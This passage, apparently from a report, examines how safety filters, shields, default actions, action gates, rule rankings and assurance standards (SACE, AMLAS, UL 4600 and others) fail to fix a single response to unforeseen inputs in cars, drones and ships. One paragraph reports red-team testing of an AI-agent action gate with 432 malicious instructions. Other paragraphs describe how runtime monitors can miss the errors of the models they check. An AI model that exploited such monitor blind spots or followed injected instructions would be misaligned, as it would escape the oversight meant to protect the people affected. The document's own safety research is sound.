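At 47 metres or more, the rule excludes nothing. Between 47 and 33.3 metres, it excludes some accelerations but leaves a continuous range, from holding speed or braking gently to an emergency stop. At exactly 33.3 metres it allows only one action, and at any shorter distance it allows none. An obstacle could first come into view at any distance, so it is very unlikely to do so at exactly 33.3 metres. If the car can also steer, the range of choices is usually wider.

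At 30 metres, no action keeps the rule. If the car brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second. If it accelerates as hard as it can, it hits at 22.8 metres per second, with 13 times the energy. The rule only separates actions that keep it from actions that break it, so on its own it gives no basis for choosing braking over accelerating.

A driver can end up in this position through no fault of their own. Zheng and colleagues point out that a change in the situation, such as another vehicle cutting in, can make a safe state unsafe before the car has moved. They call the states from which no available action avoids failure the *inevitable failure set*. An unforeseen object that appears at short range can put a car straight into that set.

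All of this assumes that the car can tell whether it is facing an obstacle. Suppose it detects something pale and square at 45 metres that could be a plastic bag or a concrete block. The car may accelerate at no more than 0.92 if the object is a block, but the whole range is admissible if it is a bag, which does not count as an obstacle. At 30 metres, no action is admissible for a block and every action is admissible for a bag. The rule is clear in both cases, but the car cannot apply it without identifying the object.

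The developers could tell the car to treat every unidentified object as solid. That makes the rule usable, but it is an extra decision about how to handle uncertainty, and it would leave the car with no admissible action when a carrier bag is 30 metres away. Or they could require safety only with a probability of at least 1 − ε, as Zheng and colleagues do, where the user chooses the tolerated risk ε. If the car gives the object a 10% chance of being concrete, then accelerating at +2 from 45 metres carries a 10% risk of an unavoidable collision. A tolerance of 20% permits this, but a tolerance of 5% does not. Whether the car may accelerate then depends on the chosen tolerance and on the doubtful 10% estimate.

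Properties about the system itself are much easier to evaluate than properties about the world. A pump can add up the dose it has delivered in the past hour, however strange its latest sensor reading is, as long as its records are accurate. This is a good reason to write properties about the machine where possible, but the total dose doesn't determine which rate below the maximum the pump should use.

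Adding properties narrows the choice of action, and with enough of them, developers might leave only one permitted action in each situation they considered. But each added property also makes it more likely that an unusual situation will leave no permitted action, and unforeseen inputs tend to produce unusual situations.

### How safety filters choose one action

Engineers who build safety filters generally accept that several actions may be safe, and have standard ways to choose one. Most of these methods check the normal controller's proposed command and, if it is unsafe, replace it with the closest safe one. For example, the robot in *From Words to Safety* (2025) has a library of simple movements. Its filter discards those that would reduce the safety margin too quickly and picks the remaining one nearest to the proposed movement. The robot therefore moves more smoothly than it would if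 it switched abruptly to a backup.

Many filters of this kind use a *control barrier function*, B, which is zero or more in the states that the filter counts as safe. In the version that Zheng and colleagues give, the filter chooses the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) B(present state)

Here γ, a number above 0 and up to 1, limits how much of its margin the system may use in one step. For the car, B can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance it needs to stop. At 45 metres from the obstacle, B is 45 − 33.3 = 11.7 metres. If γ is 1, the car may use all of this margin in one step, and the limit on acceleration is 0.92, as before. If γ is 0.5, it may use only half, and it has to brake at 2.39 or harder. Both settings keep the car able to stop, but the developers' choice of γ determines whether it can speed up or must slow down.

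The proposal affects what the car does even more. With the same state, the same rule and γ at 1, proposals of −4 and 0 pass unchanged, while a proposal of +1.5 becomes +0.92.

This is a weakness when the input is unforeseen, because the proposal normally comes from the model whose judgement is in doubt. *Physical AI* notes that a barrier-function filter modifies the proposed commands but keeps the policy (the learned controller) as their source. Suppose the car's main software misclassifies the concrete block as a bag and proposes to accelerate at +1.5. If the filter has separate evidence that the object is solid, perhaps from radar, it reduces this to +0.92, and the car still speeds up towards the block. Half a second later the car is 34.9 metres from the block, travelling at 20.5 metres per second, and needs exactly that distance to stop. Full braking is now the only admissible action,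 so the rule does determine what the car does, but only because the mistaken proposal led to a position with no alternatives. If the filter relies on the same classification as the main software, it passes the original +1.5. Zheng and colleagues likewise warn that a shield's guarantees are only as reliable as the model behind it, and that the controller and shield can both fail on an icy road if neither's model includes the ice.

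A switching filter instead leaves the normal controller alone until the margin falls to a set buffer, then hands control to a backup. With a buffer of 12 metres and a backup that brakes fully, the car at 45 metres would brake at 6 instead of accelerating at 0.92. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters by the states in which each leaves the proposed command unchanged, so that developers can see which intervenes least while preserving its own safety guarantee. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), an override may be either a safe default or the closest safe action. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the replacement for a blocked action "depends on the implementation of the RL agent", a program that learns by trial and error. The paper's agent takes the permitted action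 with the highest learned value.

Even in an idealised setting, safety properties can determine when to intervene without determining what to do instead. Cano Córdoba's mathematical result concerns a game between a system and its environment, where the system knows the possible moves and their effects. If the system has a safe strategy, minimal shields exist and all block the same proposals. But they can replace a blocked proposal with different actions, because any safe strategy can supply the replacements.

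To choose a replacement, the thesis adds a score for each state. The score can be *controllability*, the longest observation delay under which the system could still stay safe from that state, or *robustness*, the smallest number of steps from that state to an unsafe one. The thesis proves that the two scores can differ by an arbitrarily large amount. In its grid-world experiments, shields that maximised either score tended to need fewer interventions. Both scores seem sensible for an unforeseen input, since they favour room for error and do not depend on the action recommended by the doubtful model. But both are additions to the safety property, and a developer has to choose between them.

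The choice among permitted actions can greatly affect safety. Some shields permit an action if the best chance of avoiding harm after taking it is at least λ times the best chance available from any action, where λ is between 0 and 1. In an example adapted from the thesis, a robot can either leave a room, which is nearly safe, or wait. Waiting carries a 1% chance of harm and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. With λ at 0.99, the shield permits waiting every time, because the robot could still leave at the next step. But a robot that waits 100 times has a 63% chance of coming to harm.

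### Adding a default action

Defenders of fixed properties could accept all this and add something to complete the choice, such as a default action, a permit-or-refuse verdict, or a ranking of the properties. Changing the addition while keeping the properties fixed, then checking whether the system acts differently, would show what the addition contributes.

A default action is an easy way to settle what the system does when its integrity properties don't determine the next action. In the car example, full braking uses up none of the margin, so it is admissible wherever any acceleration is. A car that brakes fully whenever its filter rejects a proposal therefore always has an action to take, and at 30 metres, where no acceleration is admissible, it still takes the least harmful one available. But at 45 metres, a default of holding a steady speed for the next half second would also satisfy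 the rule, so the developer decided the car's action by choosing full braking as the default.

The properties are important because they let the developer check the default in advance, in every state of the model. However, the check covers only what the model includes, and this model does not include a vehicle behind the car.

In *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), fixed properties determine the next action about as fully as they can in a working monitor. The monitor supervises robots that work alongside people. Computer-checked proofs show that its response is deterministic, that the safety policy always permits that response, and that no permitted action is less restrictive. The last property depends on the designers' ranking of actions by severity. If the policy permits both slowing down and stopping, and slowing down ranks as less severe, the monitor slows the robot. If the designers had programmed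 it to take the most restrictive permitted action, it would stop the robot under the same policy. The permitted actions also depend on a level of risk that the monitor calculates from the state it has recorded, so the proofs don't protect against errors in that record.

### Permitting or refusing

The answer can also be made unique by having the system only permit or refuse a proposed action, rather than choose among all possible actions. If the system can evaluate its integrity properties, exactly one of these two verdicts is correct.

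A verdict on a proposed action does not by itself determine what the system does next. When the car's filter rejects an acceleration of +1.5, the rejection leaves open whether the car holds its speed or brakes for the next half second. Permission has no effect until something else has proposed an acceptable action.

Refusal works better in software, where it often changes nothing. *Never the Number* (2026) proposes that software agents refuse any unsupported request and turn each confirmed intent into exactly one effect, though the intent determines which effect that is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses constraints to determine which behaviours an agent may consider. The agent then chooses the one with the highest expected value, evaluating deferral and deliberate inaction in the same way as any other option. This suits moving machines better because it accounts for the consequences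 of doing nothing, but the choice depends on the estimated values, which an unforeseen input can easily distort.

A gate that only permits or refuses actions does not choose them, but it can prevent a good deal of harm. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a system for running AI agents in which every action must pass through one gate. If the gate allows an action, it issues a single-use token for that action, and the system carries out no action without its token. A checking program went through all 291 reachable states of a small model of this mechanism and found no way around the gate. Soni also confirmed that the checker could detect a fault by running it on deliberately broken versions of the model. In a separate test, a language model received 432 malicious instructions, and none of them led to a real action.

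The original rules on action safety in Soni's system held without change through six further releases, which added memory, tools, groups of agents and a self-improvement process. Over those releases, the number of tests grew from 122 to 563. The whole procedure took 0.021 milliseconds per request, so it would be fast enough even for a system with very little time.

This works largely because the central rule is about the system's own tokens. The gate can check for a valid token whatever is happening outside the system, and developers do not have to predict what the model will propose. The rule is also easy to satisfy, since a gate that refused everything would satisfy it. Deciding when to issue a token is harder. The decision depends on the kind of action and on a score for novelty and risk, so an unforeseen input with a misleadingly low score could receive a valid token. Soni lets the system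 tighten its policy by itself but requires a human to approve any loosening. That is sensible for software that can safely refuse to act, but it would be risky for an infusion pump, which may not be able to refuse safely.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make a more general case for fixed invariants in *Assured Autonomy*, arguing that systems need more formal structure as they gain autonomy. Prompt instructions cannot enforce a limit, and training penalties do not guarantee that a model will respect one. In operations such as logistics, a plan that exceeds the available capacity cannot be carried out, however plausible it looks, and limits must hold at every stage of the plan, not only at the end. This is a convincing argument for checking hard limits outside the model. Dai and colleagues also call for stress tests against rare events and for rules on monitoring, escalation and deferral.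 They would tie each aspect of assurance to a measurable signal, a planned response and a person responsible for escalation. Their invariants therefore work alongside separate rules for deciding what to do. The paper is conceptual, so it does not show how well the combination would perform.

### Ranking the properties when they conflict

Priorities address a different difficulty, which arises when each property can be satisfied alone but not together with the others. Suppose the obstacle is 60 metres ahead of the car, and a lorry is following so closely that it will hit the car if the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared. The obstacle rule alone permits any acceleration, and the lorry rule alone permits anything from −3 to +2. Together they leave no permitted acceleration while the lorry stays close, because the car needs 66.7 metres to stop when braking at 3 metres per second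 squared.

If the obstacle rule ranks higher, the car can brake at 3.33, which is just enough to stop in time but slightly over the lorry's limit. If the lorry rule ranks higher, the car brakes at 3 and hits the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second (14 mph). The properties are the same in both cases, so the ranking determines how hard the car brakes. A sensible ranking depends on what the obstacle is. Most people would rank the lorry rule higher if the obstacle were a plastic bag and the obstacle rule higher if it were a child, but a car facing an unforeseen input may not know which it is.

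*Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* (Jones, Wray and Laird, 2026) sorts conflicts between rules by cause. Some rules contradict each other outright or appeal to values that cannot be measured on a common scale. Others are consistent, but the available actions cannot satisfy them all, because there is too little time or space or because satisfying one rule makes it impossible to satisfy another. Uncertainty can create a conflict or make it worse. Developers can often find contradictory rules before deployment by examining the rules. They cannot do the same for conflicts that arise from the situation, because they would have to anticipate every way the rules and the world might interact.

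Ranking rules does not help when a rule conflicts with itself. In one of the paper's simulations, an autonomous naval ship has a standing duty to stop pirate attacks. Pirates attack four merchant ships at the same time, and the naval ship can reach only one of them. The same duty applies to all four attacks, so ranking duties cannot determine which one the ship should stop. Over 1,000 simulated cases, Jones and colleagues compared three ways to choose. The ship could go to the nearest attack, to the merchant ship with the highest likely ransom, or to the one where its arrival would save the most ransom on average. The last did best, which is unsurprising because the simulation measured success by the ransom saved.

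In a variation on this scenario, the ship has received a memo reporting that merchant ships of all sizes are now being fitted with water cannon, and two of the four merchant ships can defend themselves. If the ship ignores the memo, it sometimes protects ships that could have defended themselves and leaves the others exposed. The ship still has the same duty, but the new fact changes the best way to carry it out.

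In another scenario, a ship with urgent orders to return to base learns that a sailor has fallen overboard, and searching uses fuel the ship needs to get home. A policy that weighs the value of a rescue against that of returning does well on average. But under this policy the ship sometimes turns back after spotting the sailor, which violates a common belief that rescue becomes a duty once the person is in sight. Jones and colleagues found that another policy did nearly as well. Under that policy, the ship abandons the search if fuel runs low before it spots the sailor, but always completes the rescue once it has spotted them. A simple ranking of "rescue" and "return" cannot express this, because the right order depends on what the ship has seen. A more detailed ranking could, if someone had thought of the case beforehand.

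These scenarios are limited as evidence because Jones and colleagues did not ask people what they would decide, and they assumed that the ship already had the relevant knowledge. Finding that knowledge quickly may be the harder problem for a real system. Jones and colleagues acknowledge a tension between responding in time and evaluating the situation properly.

Their last example, which they reasoned through without reporting a simulation, involves a pirate attack and an unidentified object drifting in the shipping lane. The ship's rules require it to respond to the attack and to inspect drifting objects. If it stays to inspect the object, it will reach the pirates too late, and if it leaves, it may never find the object again. It can follow both rules by sending a small aerial drone, normally used to track lifeboats, to mark the object with a beacon, then dealing with the pirates and inspecting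 the object afterwards. The rules seemed incompatible only because the ship was considering its usual actions, and no ranking of the rules would have led it to use the drone.

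## What safety assurance methods ask for outside the intended conditions

The naval ship's developers could not have listed every such use of a drone in advance, but they would still have had to convince somebody, usually a regulator or a customer, that the ship was safe to deploy. Safety engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Limiting the argument to a stated setting makes it manageable, but the argument no longer applies once the system leaves that setting. Developers therefore need a further argument for what happens outside it, and several published methods set out what that argument should contain.

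### Stage 7 of the York guidance

In the York guidance, known as SACE, Hawkins and colleagues divide the claim that a system is safe into two parts. The first covers operation inside the operational domain model (ODM), their term for the operational design domain, and the second covers operation outside it. Stage 7 of the eight stages supports the second part. The July 2026 version mainly revised a different stage, so this advice has changed little since 2022.

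A system can operate autonomously outside its ODM for several reasons. Conditions may change without warning, as when a car encounters a flash flood. The boundary may be vague, as when a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow encounters sleet. The system may also detect the boundary too late, or detect it in time when nobody can take over, in which case continuing may be the safest option. Hawkins and colleagues expect any period of operation outside the ODM to be short.

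Developers first assess what could happen outside the ODM. They describe the conditions they expect there, derive scenarios from them, and identify the hazardous ones with an established technique such as Hazop. In Hazop, a team applies prompts like "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a design. The guidance gives the example of a drone that is blown out to sea by severe weather and loses contact with its base station. Landing at once would be sensible over a field but perhaps not over water, and an analysis that considered only the land around the base would miss this.

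Next, developers have to show that the system can recognise the boundary of its ODM. In practice it recognises an approximation, because its sensors do not measure everything in the definition. For example, an ODM may set a maximum rain intensity, which a car may judge by whether its fast wipers have come on. Hawkins and colleagues accept this substitute because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. The domain can also have gaps. A system that looks for tumours in scans may have enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, so a 55-year-old is outside its domain.

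Simplifying a boundary can introduce errors. In another example, a drone is allowed to fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it checks only that the wind is below 12 km/h. The lower figure leaves a margin for slow or inaccurate readings. If the drone averages its readings, however, a wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 25 km/h would pass the check even though the gusts exceed the limit. Developers therefore have to justify the approximation. They must also consider four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system could recognise the situation at the wrong time, recognise it mistakenly, or continue to recognise it for too long or too short a period. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a system that keeps switching between "inside" and "outside" should treat itself as outside for a minimum time.

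Developers then examine the transitions across the boundary, using a model with four states. The system is either inside or outside its ODM, and it operates either autonomously or non-autonomously (usually under human control). The table shows how Hawkins and colleagues rate each transition.

| From | To autonomous, inside | To autonomous, outside | To non-autonomous, inside | To non-autonomous, outside |
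|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | – | Higher risk | Safe if handover succeeds in time | Safe if handover succeeds in time |
| Autonomous, outside | Should be safe | – | Should be safe | Should be safe |
| Non-autonomous, inside | Normal | Should never happen | – | Should be safe |
| Non-autonomous, outside | Normal | Should never happen | Should be safe | – |

A transition from autonomous to human control can go wrong if it happens at the wrong time. If an autonomous ship that can navigate only in wide channels keeps control for too long, it enters a channel too narrow for it. If it gives up control unexpectedly in a wide channel, the crew may not be ready to take over.

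The ratings seem too lenient for a system operating autonomously outside its ODM. A handover that begins inside the ODM counts as safe only if it succeeds in time, but this condition doesn't apply to one that begins outside, even though the person taking over probably has less time and a worse situation to deal with. Hawkins and colleagues do warn elsewhere that people monitor automation badly, lose their skills through lack of practice, and sometimes override a system that was behaving safely. The model also has no separate state for a driverless car that has stopped with nobody able to take over. Such a car presumably counts as non-autonomous and outside the ODM, even if it is standing in floodwater.

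Developers wait until after this analysis to define a *minimum risk strategy*, which sets out what the system should do. The best strategy is often to return to the ODM. For instance, a submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth should rise. A car caught in extreme weather needs a different strategy because it cannot change the weather. Hawkins and colleagues write that the strategy may be "a set of behaviours rather than a specific action", and compare it to the safe modes of spacecraft. A satellite in safe mode turns its solar panels towards the sun, points its antenna at the ground and waits for commands. These actions don't depend on identifying the fault, so safe modes are well suited to unforeseen faults.

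They add that developers may need "a set of principles or heuristics" to cover every situation, because the best response depends on the state of the system and its surroundings. A heuristic leaves some of the decision to the system. "Return to the ODM as quickly as possible" is enough for the submersible, which only has to rise, but the drone over the sea would still have to choose between a direct route into the wind, which might exhaust its battery, and a longer route with less wind.

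Finally, developers have to show both that the strategy reduces the risk to an acceptable level and that the system carries it out, since a system can carry out a bad strategy perfectly. They can test the real system, simulate it or formally verify a model of it, and then assemble the results into the safety case.

Stage 7 applies only when a system leaves its ODM, and many unforeseen inputs occur inside it. The Tempe car met every condition Uber had set for its tests, so a Stage 7 strategy would not have taken effect. SACE covers such cases in earlier stages, where developers identify hazardous scenarios and failures inside the ODM. If they overlook a scenario, the system may have no strategy for it. SACE also concentrates on individual systems. A strategy of stopping and asking for help could pass every activity for one car and still block a city when a thousand cars follow it at once,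 as the San Francisco power cut showed.

### How other methods compare

York's companion method, AMLAS, covers a single machine-learning component, such as a detector of road signs. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages. In the last stage, developers record the assumptions the component's safety depends on, including the inputs it is likely to receive, and plan how to identify when it is operating outside its safe scope. If monitoring shows that the component no longer meets its safety requirements, the wider system must have a way to recover, such as switching to another component or operating mode. AMLAS leaves the design of this response to the people who build the wider system.

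The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, publishes a list of objectives, SCSC-153B, with examples of how to meet them. One objective is that a system should tolerate operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs, which means detecting them and responding appropriately. The system could reuse the last good input, substitute a constant safe value, take a value from another subsystem, replace the input with the closest familiar one, or declare the result invalid. The Club requires none of these, but expects developers to explain and justify what they count as "appropriate".

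These options can have very different effects. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second cannot interpret its latest distance reading, so it reuses the last good one, which was 60 metres. A second later, the true distance is 40 metres, less than the 42 metres the Tempe car needed to stop from that speed. Replacing an input with the closest familiar one could be just as bad if the system then treats a person pushing a bicycle as a vehicle. But reusing a reading for a second would do no harm in a system that monitors the temperature of a large water tank. The fourth version of the objectives, described in the Safety Critical Systems Club's record for *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), still leaves users to justify what "appropriate" and "suitable" mean in their own case.

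ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, a subject it calls *safety of the intended functionality*. It distinguishes scenarios that developers know about from those they do not, and hazardous scenarios from harmless ones. Its published contents list (ISO, 2022) includes separate evaluations of the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios, as well as types of measure such as modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority. An unforeseen input in service may well be an unknown hazardous scenario. The standard addresses the overall risk that remains from such scenarios, but does not specify what a vehicle should do when it meets one.

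ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the component, analyse how it could fail to meet them, support an assurance argument with evidence, and plan measures for after release, such as monitoring in the field.

UL 4600 covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case built from explicit claims and supplied long lists of prompts on what it should consider. But the standard has no pass/fail criteria for safety, sets no acceptable level of risk and prescribes no technology, as UL's *Intent and key principles* explains.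 In principle, developers could meet it with a well-supported argument for any of several responses to unforeseen inputs.

| Method | Detection | Planned response | Evidence that the response works | Particular action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACE, Stage 7 | Required | Required | Required | Not specified |
| AMLAS | Required | Required of the wider system | Mostly a matter for the wider system's safety case | Not specified |
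| SCSC-153B | Needed to meet the objective | Needed, and must be "appropriate" | Expected, as for every objective | Examples only |
| ISO 21448 | If the chosen measures depend on it | Measures to reduce risk | Evaluation of the remaining risk | Not specified |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Monitoring after release | If the safety requirements call for it | Part of the assurance argument | Not specified |
| UL 4600 | If the safety case depends on it | If the safety case depends on it | Part of the safety case | Not specified |

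Evidence that a response usually works may not apply in the place where the system needs it. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a way to expose this. ISO 26262 is the road vehicle standard for malfunctions, and its risk ratings depend partly on whether a driver could avoid the harm. For vehicles without a driver, they rate the fallback instead, from T0 (a seamless transfer to a redundant system) to T3 (no achievable fallback). They then compare the rating that developers claimed at the design stage with the one that the evidence supports in a given scene:

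ΔT = T_achievable − T_designed

Suppose developers claim T1 because their car can pull onto the hard shoulder. On roads where the shoulder is blocked, the car can only stop in its lane, which is T2, so ΔT is 1. The developers then have to qualify the claim, collect more evidence or exclude such roads from the domain. A ΔT of 2 or more makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless they change the design or the domain. Developers must also report details for each claim, such as the type of fault, the deadline, the success rate with its confidence interval, and where the vehicle stopped.

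The proposal would make it harder for developers to use an average success rate to hide the conditions where a fallback works less well. A car that can pull over on 95% of roads would need a separate, weaker claim for the other 5%. But developers have to name the type of fault and describe the scene before they can assign a rating, so they cannot rate the fallback for an event that nobody has thought of.

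### Leaving the response to the developer

Developers using any of these methods are expected to justify how they deal with the risk, but none of the methods specifies how the system should respond. SACE comes closest, since it rules out starting autonomous operation outside the ODM. Under SACE, time outside the ODM should also be short, which counts against continuing indefinitely when there is an alternative. Like integrity properties, these conditions exclude some actions but don't determine which of the remaining ones the system should take.

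York's earlier web guidance left the same question open. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.6.2 Defining safe system response to changes* sets developers the objective of defining a safe response to potentially unsafe changes during operation. It notes that handing control back to an operator may be the safest response to one change but unsafe for another. Its "Practical guidance" section reads "To be determined" in both a copy from 2024 and the University of York's copy from August 2026. In 2024, the index page above it, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *2.6 Handling change during operation*, marked guidance as available for monitoring a system but not for responding to what the monitoring finds. Another page in the series, the University of York's *3.2.1 Managing failures of machine learned elements*, also still has "To be determined" in place of advice.

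The gap is somewhat smaller than the unfilled pages suggest, because SACE, first issued in 2022, gives developers a full procedure for a closely related problem. The procedure helps them arrive at a response and defend it, but they still have to think of the response themselves.

Hawkins and colleagues have a good reason to stop there, because no single response is safe for a submersible, a drone and a car. Even for one machine, the right response depends on who bears the risk and how much they accept. Suppose the drone over the sea can either ditch in the water, which destroys it but hurts nobody, or fly home over a crowded beach with a weak battery. If it has a 1% chance of crashing on the beach, and a crash there has a 10% chance of injuring someone, flying home carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of injury. The owner might accept that to save an expensive machine, but the people on the beach probably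 would not. If the drone is carrying blood for an emergency operation, the patient has a strong interest in it getting home. A standard for all drones cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what the drone carries and whom it flies over.

SACE requires the minimum risk strategy to take account of the risks that stakeholders accept. But Hawkins and colleagues observe that the people who bear the risk are often not the people who judge it. For example, a car's passengers and other road users bear the risk of its strategy, while the engineers who build the car decide whether that risk is acceptable. The guidance therefore calls for developers to document and communicate their reasons for accepting it.

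UL 4600 is weaker on this point. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, developers do not have to reveal technical information from the safety case to the public or any third party. An assessment report covers how far they have met the standard's requirements, but not the safety case's contents. People can be exposed to a strategy they cannot examine. This undermines the argument for leaving the content to developers, since the strategy can hardly reflect what stakeholders accept if they do not know what it is.

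Assurance methods could also require more without prescribing an action. For example, they could make developers specify how soon a response must begin and what the system does if it still cannot identify the problem by then. A submersible and a car could meet both requirements with different responses. These requirements would make developers address the case in which the system can detect only that something is unfamiliar, which an instruction to "respond appropriately" allows them to skip.

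### Testing a strategy for the unforeseen

Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can analyse only the conditions outside the ODM that they can imagine. Developers can therefore test a strategy only on those conditions. Suppose they show that their strategy works in snow, floods and strong winds, all of which are outside the ODM. They have then assured the system for a larger domain, made up of the original domain and these extra conditions, but anything outside the larger domain is still unforeseen. The same problem returns each time they imagine and test further conditions.

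An example in AMLAS also depends on what developers expect. They test a stop sign detector in simulated fog of increasing density and find that it meets its requirement up to a level of 0.5. If that is denser than the fog they expect in normal operation, Paterson and colleagues allow them to argue that the detector is robust enough. The argument is reasonable, but it does not cover smoke from a burning lorry unless somebody thought to test for it.

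Each round of testing still reduces the risk, especially if developers deal with the most common cases first, and they can estimate how much remains. A statistical method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next event will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds of event have each occurred only once, then about 0.4% of future unusual events should be of a kind not yet recorded. Such an estimate could help developers evaluate unknown scenarios under ISO 21448. However, it assumes future events will come from the same mixture as past ones, which stops being true when a company expands to another city or an attacker chooses the input. It also does not show how harmful the new kinds will be, or whether the strategy will work on them.

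Testing the strategy itself takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a fallback succeeds at least 99% of the time, developers need 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. The result holds only for situations like those in the trials, so after 299 successful stops on wet roads, developers would still know very little about stopping in a flood.

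Developers can avoid part of the problem by choosing a strategy that works whatever the input is. A car that brakes gently for every object it cannot identify needs working brakes, enough grip and enough room behind it. Developers can test this response at different levels of grip and following distances without listing the objects. A satellite's safe mode has the same advantage. The strategy fails if the unforeseen event removes something it depends on. A flash flood, for example, takes the car outside its intended conditions and reduces its grip at the same time, and stopping in rising water may be the worst thing it could do. Developers therefore still have to imagine how the response could fail, but there are far fewer ways for it to fail than objects a car might meet.

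Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse what causes uncertainty in safety arguments for AI-based systems and identify extensions to conventional assurance that could bring these systems closer to the integrity of conventional ones. They suggest that combining the extensions in a single framework may partly reduce the gaps. This modest claim is probably appropriate for unforeseen inputs, because some uncertainty will remain whatever evidence developers add.

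Burton and colleagues (2020) described a *semantic gap* between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. Uber's failure to provide for jaywalkers may be an example. If the specification also left out jaywalkers, testing the software against it would not reveal the omission.

*Runtime assurance* reduces how much developers have to prove about the AI. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes one design in which a safety switch, much like a switching filter, changes from a machine-learning model to a backup that is always safe but performs poorly. The switch and the backup are conventional software, so developers can focus on assuring those parts. They do not have to foresee how the model will react to a strange input, because the switch checks the model's output regardless of what caused it. The Club also describes a design in which several models vote, but models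 that share training data may all make the same mistake.

Like a safety filter, the switch can fail on the same inputs as the model. Suppose the model produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 decisions, and the switch misses one unsafe output in 10,000. If these errors are independent, an unsafe output gets through once in 10 million decisions. Now suppose that in 1% of the model's errors, whatever caused the error also causes the switch to miss it, perhaps because both rely on the same camera. Unsafe outputs then get through about once in 100,000 decisions, a hundred times as often. Developers can measure how often the switch misses known errors, but they have no comparable way to measure how often an unforeseen input will cause both to fail. Giving the model and the switch separate sensors should help. The design also needs a response that is always safe, and an aircraft, for example, has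 none.

Monitoring after release helps developers prepare later systems for situations that earlier ones were not designed to handle. Paterson and colleagues cite a framework by Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai for uncrewed aircraft that taxi by themselves, which links performance measures to specific recovery mechanisms. They also describe an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, whose developers had used AMLAS. During deployment, a hazard emerged that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly report cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis, which should protect later patients. The first affected patient's safety would have depended on a clinician noticing the unmarked tissue.

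## Driving: when stopping, continuing and obeying directions conflict

A driverless car has nobody on board who can take over, so it must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* by itself. The standard SAE J3016, the source of most of the industry's vocabulary, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that gets the car there.

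Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state because the minimal risk can still be high. A car that has stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night may have had no safer option and still be in great danger. The group also objects to calling a stop a minimal risk manoeuvre if the car makes it without analysing its surroundings. Such a stop may end well, but any other manoeuvre might too.

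### Where to stop

A car in trouble on a freeway can stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder or drive on to the next exit. The table compares these options for a car travelling at 29 metres per second (65 mph). It assumes the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared to stop in its lane. To stop on the shoulder, the car takes 5 seconds to change lane and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. To reach the exit, it drives 2 kilometres at 20 metres per second.

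| Manoeuvre | Time (s) | Distance (m) | What the car still needs | What the road has to offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | 7 | 105 | Brakes, and enough steering to hold the lane | Following traffic that can stop too |
| Stop on the shoulder | 15 | 285 | Also a view of the shoulder and of any lane it crosses | A shoulder that is wide and empty |
| Leave the road | 100 | 2,000 | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving | An open exit with somewhere to park beyond it |

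To reach a better stopping place, a car has to drive for longer with the problem that made it abandon the trip. A car with one failed camera can probably keep driving safely for 100 seconds, but a car that has encountered something its software cannot interpret may be unable to determine whether it can do so for even 15 seconds.

Stopping in lane is the easiest option for the car to carry out, but it relies most on the driver behind to avoid a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 8, it would stop in 25 metres, and the car behind hits it at nearly 15 metres per second (33 mph). If it brakes at 4, both cars stop with more than 6 metres between them. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car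 that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line. They varied the braking and the reaction times of the vehicle behind, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. J3016 gives stopping in lane as an example of *failure mitigation*, which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

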